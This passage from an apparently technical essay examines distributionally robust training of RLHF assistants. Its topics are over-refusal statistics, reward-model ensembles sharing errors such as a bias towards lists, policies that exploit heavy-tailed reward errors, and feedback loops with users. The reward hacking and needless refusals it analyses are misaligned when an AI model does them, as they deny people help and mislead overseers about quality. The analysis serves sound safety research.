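The last term depends only on the reference policy, so it stays constant during training. The developer can estimate the KL term from sampled responses. The inequality limits how fast the error can grow, but the actual growth may be slower, and $\alpha$ still has to be tuned. In the reported runs, $\alpha$ was 10 and the starting radius $\delta_0$ was zero. The best version also spread the adversary's change across several sampled responses instead of placing it all on one, which made training less sensitive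 to a single noisy score.

This radius suits errors that the policy creates by moving into unfamiliar regions. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, it depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it stays the same when the users change.

### Overcaution and refusals

People often call an assistant too cautious when it refuses a harmless request, which is known as *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain "how to kill a python process", a routine computing task, because the words look violent. The overcaution discussed so far is broader and may never produce a refusal, since the compromise assistant answers everyone, but less well than most of them would like.

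An ambiguity set that is too wide could make a system refuse harmless users. Suppose 1% of the people who ask a certain question intend harm. Helping one of them has a loss of 10, refusing a harmless user has a loss of 1, and other outcomes have no loss. Always answering then has an expected loss of 0.1, and always refusing has an expected loss of 0.99. If the set includes shares of harmful users from 0% to 20%, the worst-case losses are 2 for answering and 1 for refusing, so a developer choosing between the two by worst-case loss would refuse everyone. The same happens with any set that includes a share above 10%.

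Whether this happens in practice is unknown. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the tests of KLDPO, WDPO and TPO described earlier reported refusal rates. The nearest evidence comes from adversarial safety training, which prepares a model for the worst small disturbance to its inputs or internal activations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) measured over-refusal after several kinds of safety training. On Llama-3-8B, the over-refusal rate was 39.5% after ordinary refusal training and 28.5% after latent adversarial training. On Llama-2-7B, it was 51.0% after refusal training and 17.5% after another adversarial method. Adversarial training led to less over-refusal than ordinary training in both comparisons, but without figures for the original models it is unclear whether it raised or lowered the rate. The evidence is also indirect because these methods guard against attacks on a model, which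 have little to do with a change in its users.

Research on over-refusal mostly points to other causes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to harmless phrases that appear in harmful training examples and become cues to refuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The audit compares models from different developers, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single training method. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that it remains difficult to reject attacks while answering harmless requests that look similar. But *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective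 Optimization* (2025) found that longer training could reduce both over-refusal and vulnerability to attack.

### Errors that nobody can undo

A defender of DRO can reply that some mistakes are permanent. A developer who finds that an assistant is too formal for its new users can retrain it, but retraining comes too late for someone it has already given dangerous medical advice. On this view, a steady loss of quality is worth accepting to avoid a disaster, and regret is the wrong criterion because a missed improvement adds as much regret as an equally large harm.

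Part of this argument is about the loss rather than the ambiguity set. If helping a harmful user in the example above has a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, always answering has an expected loss of 10 at the original 1% share of harmful users, so the developer would refuse even without an ambiguity set. Permanent harm should count heavily in the loss whichever method the developer uses.

An ambiguity set is useful when the harm is severe and its frequency is uncertain. If answering a harmful user does 1,000 times as much harm as answering an ordinary user does good, refusing is better once more than about one user in a thousand intends harm. A sample of a few hundred users is too small to show whether the true share is above that threshold. This justifies a set that lets the share of harmful users vary, but not one that lets every preference about tone and length vary just as widely, since guarding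 against those changes prevents no serious harm. A developer could apply a worst-case criterion to medical and other high-stakes requests, and use a regret criterion or ordinary training for the rest.

Refusing to answer can also cause serious harm. Someone who has taken too many painkillers and asks whether the dose is dangerous may suffer permanent harm if the assistant declines to answer. If the loss function assigns that refusal only a small penalty, a larger ambiguity set will only make the assistant more likely to refuse.

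## How the wrong set gives false safety

A worst-case bound is guaranteed to hold only if the ambiguity set contains the deployment distribution. Otherwise the loss may still stay below the bound, but the calculation doesn't ensure it. So a developer who sees a low loss after release can't tell from that alone whether the set contained the deployment distribution.

### Newcomers outside the set

Suppose that 25% of the people who use the first assistant are newcomers of type D and the rest resemble the training population. The loss is

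$$0.75\times0.215+0.25\times1.0\approx0.411.$$

This is higher than both the KL bound of 0.339 (radius 0.138) and the Wasserstein bound of 0.360 (radius 0.3). No KL radius would have been large enough, because type D is absent from the data. The newcomers want 2.65 units more directness than the average user in the training population, so a Wasserstein set needs a radius of $0.25\times2.65\approx0.66$ to include them. At that radius the bound is 0.505, and the developer would have shipped the compromise, with a loss of 0.4.

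With only 10% newcomers, the loss is 0.294, which is below both bounds. The Wasserstein bound had to hold because its set contains this population. The KL bound of 0.339 holds by luck, since it would have failed if type D's loss had been above about 1.46 instead of 1.0, and the developer had no judgments from type D with which to estimate that loss.

### One set can fail both ways

The KL set's worst case raises type C from 5% to 18% of users and leaves type D at 0%. Suppose a rival assistant has losses of 0.2 for type A, 0.4 for types B and C, and 1.0 for type D. Its nominal loss is 0.26, higher than the first assistant's 0.215, but it serves type C much better. Its KL bound is 0.311, so the developer ships the rival.

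Then the 25% of newcomers arrive, and type C's share doesn't grow.

| Assistant | Nominal loss | KL bound | Loss with 25% newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.215 | 0.339 | 0.411 |
| Rival | 0.260 | 0.311 | 0.445 |

The rival's loss is 0.034 higher than the first assistant's would have been, which is overcaution, and 0.134 higher than the rival's own bound, which is false safety. A larger radius fixes neither problem, because the developer still ships the rival, and the rival's actual loss of 0.445 still exceeds its KL bound. That bound can never rise above 0.4, the rival's highest loss on the types in the data. A developer who notices overcaution therefore can't conclude that the system is safe.

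### Distances and averages that miss the change

A Wasserstein set can include type D and still fail if the ground cost puts D too far from type A. Suppose people who want the gentlest answers (A) often switch straight to wanting the bluntest (D) once they trust the assistant. The distance between A and D should then be small, even though they are at opposite ends of the directness scale. If that distance is 1, a radius of 0.3 is just large enough to cover 30% of users making this switch. The developer who used the directness scale put the same change at a distance of 0.9, so the same radius excluded it. The developer reported a bound of 0.360, but the loss after the switch is 0.485.

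Moment sets can fail when users split into camps. The earlier set, which let average directness rise by 0.3 and capped the spread at twice its original level, bounded the loss at 0.329. A population of 67.5% type A and 32.5% type C has a permitted average but too much spread to be in the set, and its loss is 0.36, which is above the bound. The developer estimated the cap from a population with many moderate users, so the set excludes divided populations like this one.

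An average can also hide a conflict between users even when the guarantee holds. In the earlier example, the average reward was 0.6, but 40% of users got nothing. A guarantee of 0.6 would be correct there, and would mislead the developer only if they took it to apply to each user.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* lists rules for combining the scores, including using the lowest score for each answer. This rule takes the worst case over a set that contains only the trained models.

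Write model $j$'s score for answer $y$ as $r_j(y)=q(y)+c(y)+u_j(y)$, where $q$ is the true quality, $c$ an error that all the models share and $u_j$ the model's own error. The lowest score is

$$\min_j r_j(y)=q(y)+c(y)+\min_j u_j(y),$$

so the shared error remains in full. Suppose a plain answer has a quality of 0.7 and a bulleted list 0.5, every model overrates lists by 0.4, and individual errors are at most 0.05. The list's lowest score is at least 0.85 and the plain answer's is at most 0.75. Even the most pessimistic rule picks the list.

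Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this pattern in practice. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on preference data. The resulting 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but those with different pretraining often chose different answers as the best of 16. Combining the models into ensembles helped. On a summarisation task, another model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's in 90% of cases when an ensemble of differently pretrained models made the choice, and in 85.3% when a single model did. But when they trained an assistant on an ensemble's scores, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Every model in the ensemble rewarded the list format. Eisenstein and colleagues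 suggest that training pushes the policy towards unfamiliar answers, where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Later work explains why adding models doesn't fix this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that fits the models' common bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no one can detect such a bias from the scores alone. If the true quality of lists were 0.4 higher and the shared error 0.4 lower, every score and the disagreement between models would be the same.

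The shared error can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human labels. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. The panel's majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have matched it on about 94%. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels differed from the human majority's. A third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of these differences may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a benchmark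 of preferred and rejected answers.

Some errors that reward models share come from the annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a bias in human judgments towards answers that agree with the user can produce a reward model that favours agreement, and how training then amplifies this bias. Reward models fitted to the same judgments will tend to inherit the bias, however much their pretraining differs.

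Ranking answers by the lowest score in the ensemble has shown little benefit over ranking them by the average. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 arithmetic problems. Ranking by lowest score picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and ranking by average score for 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of them were correct, so this test could have missed a modest advantage. In a training experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the ensemble's reward kept rising after the policy's accuracy on arithmetic had begun to fall.

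### Rare answers with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies another way to trust a reward too much, which is to rely on the KL penalty in RLHF. That penalty limits changes in the policy, not in the users, so a small KL divergence there is not evidence that an ambiguity set contains the deployment population.

The penalty can fail even at its intended purpose if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$ under the reference model. A policy could raise the probability of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If the policy instead gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 to answers with errors above a million,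 it adds the same 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. That policy's answers may be no better than the reference model's.

By contrast, the penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, and searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in reward for a KL divergence of 13 nats. However, they think real errors are probably related to quality, and the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found show how a modest, systematic error can do harm without a heavy tail.

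### Changes the assistant causes

An assistant affects which answers people see, who keeps using it and what they come to want, but the ambiguity sets so far assume a fixed population of users with fixed preferences. Research on *performative prediction* is about systems that change the distribution they will later face.

Departures alone can hide a failure. In the earlier deployment population, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the first assistant's average loss is 0.44. If each user stays with a probability of one minus their loss, the assistant keeps 56% of its users. Of those, 64% are type A, 32% type B, 4% type C and none type D. Their average loss is 0.225, barely above the nominal 0.215. A developer who measures only current users will therefore find that the bound holds, even though nearly half the original users have left.

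Preferences can also move towards whatever the assistant produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, the developer retrains on their choices, and users' tastes drift towards the new outputs:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

Here $w_t$ describes users' tastes in round $t$, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ describes the retrained model's average output, and $\beta$ sets the speed of the drift. Suppose every answer is either tactful or blunt, 55% of outputs are tactful, and users who see one of each choose the tactful one 55% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the tactful share reaches 76% after five rounds and 99% after ten, when users choose the tactful answer about 87% of the time. If blunt answers had started with the same small lead, they would have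 become dominant instead. A set centred on the original preferences has to be very large to include either outcome.

Mixing in enough fixed reference data leads to the same long-run result from any starting point. But at the sensitivity to taste in this example, Wei and colleagues' proof guarantees stability only if user-chosen outputs make up less than 1% of the training data. A larger share may work in practice.

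*Decision-dependent* ambiguity sets try to include such effects by letting the set change with the policy:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U(\theta)}L_Q(\theta).$$

In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) centre a KL set on a forecast of the population each policy would produce. The bound holds if the true response to a policy lies within that policy's set. As with an ordinary KL set, a group absent from the forecast is absent from every distribution in the set, so the method cannot guard against a new feature attracting an unexpected group. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) also allows moment and Wasserstein sets.

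A developer without a forecast can retrain repeatedly, each time centring the set on the latest users. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) calls a policy *stable* if it is the robust choice for the population it produces. A stable policy can still serve people badly. In the departure example, a new KL set of radius 0.138 around the remaining users gives the first assistant a bound of about 0.34, below the compromise's 0.4, so the developer keeps the first assistant and the people who left have no influence on the choice. Choosing the policy with the lowest loss on the population it produces doesn't help either, because driving dissatisfied users away lowers that loss, so the loss has to count everyone who tried the assistant.

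Qu, Jia and You (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, estimate how people will respond to a new decision from their responses to past ones, such as the demand for electric-car charging at different prices. Their Wasserstein radius has one part for sampling error and another for the gap between the new decision and those already tried. More data about old decisions shrinks only the first part. The second depends on an assumed limit on how much the population's response shifts for each unit of change in the decision. If a change of one unit in an assistant's style can move users by at most 0.3, a version half a unit from anything tried before adds 0.15 to the radius. A free plan that suddenly brings in millions of people would violate that assumption.

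The developer must also separate the assistant's influence from everything else that changed between two releases. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models the two sources of change together, since seasons, policies and markets also shift the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes sampling error in an estimated response from the error of choosing a type of model that cannot describe the real response. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it can't correct for the wrong type of model.

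### Checks before and after release

Testing on populations held out from training is the most direct check, but a few successes are weak evidence. If a bound held in all five countries tested, the true failure rate among similar countries could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Both figures assume that the tested countries are a random sample of those where the developer might launch.

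Stress tests cost less and can cover changes that no existing dataset contains. They are most useful when they come from outside the family of sets used in training, since a policy trained against a KL set has already been optimized for the worst reweightings of the data within that set. For the first assistant, a developer could calculate what share of users would have to be newcomers for the average loss to exceed the KL bound of 0.339. That share is 16% if the newcomers' loss is 1.0, 7% if it is 2.0 and under 3% if it is 5.0. The developer can then use a market forecast to check whether such shares are plausible.

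Thams and colleagues' method searches for damaging combinations of named changes. On a classifier that guessed gender from images, it found more harmful shifts than a search by reweighting, in far less time. It cannot add people who are absent from the data, so a developer also needs invented cases or newly recruited people.

After release, monitoring should cover a random sample of everyone who tries the assistant, including those who leave. In the example, sampling only the users who stay would not reveal the problem, however large the sample. The average loss in a random sample of 100 people who tried the assistant would have a standard error of about 0.035, small enough to distinguish the true average of 0.44 from the bound of 0.339.

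Monitoring also needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single outside judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as a program that checks arithmetic and a separate judge, solve this in theory. In their test on real problems, the resulting guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful. It was based on 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a precise guarantee would need about 100,000.

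*Conformal prediction* offers guarantees without a model of the population. A developer measures the loss for 100 users and takes the 91st smallest as a threshold. A new user's loss then has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, averaged over possible samples. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that the new user could equally well have been any of the 100. In a sample of 70 users of type A, 25 of type B and 5 of type C, the threshold is 0.4, but only 70% of users in the deployment population have a loss that low.

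*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal guarantees to changed populations, but the developer must supply a limit on the size of the change. To cover at least 90% of a new population whose total variation distance from the original is at most 0.05, the developer chooses a threshold that covers 95% of the original. In the example, this raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. But the deployment population is at a distance of 0.3, so the same method would require covering 120% of the original users, which is impossible.
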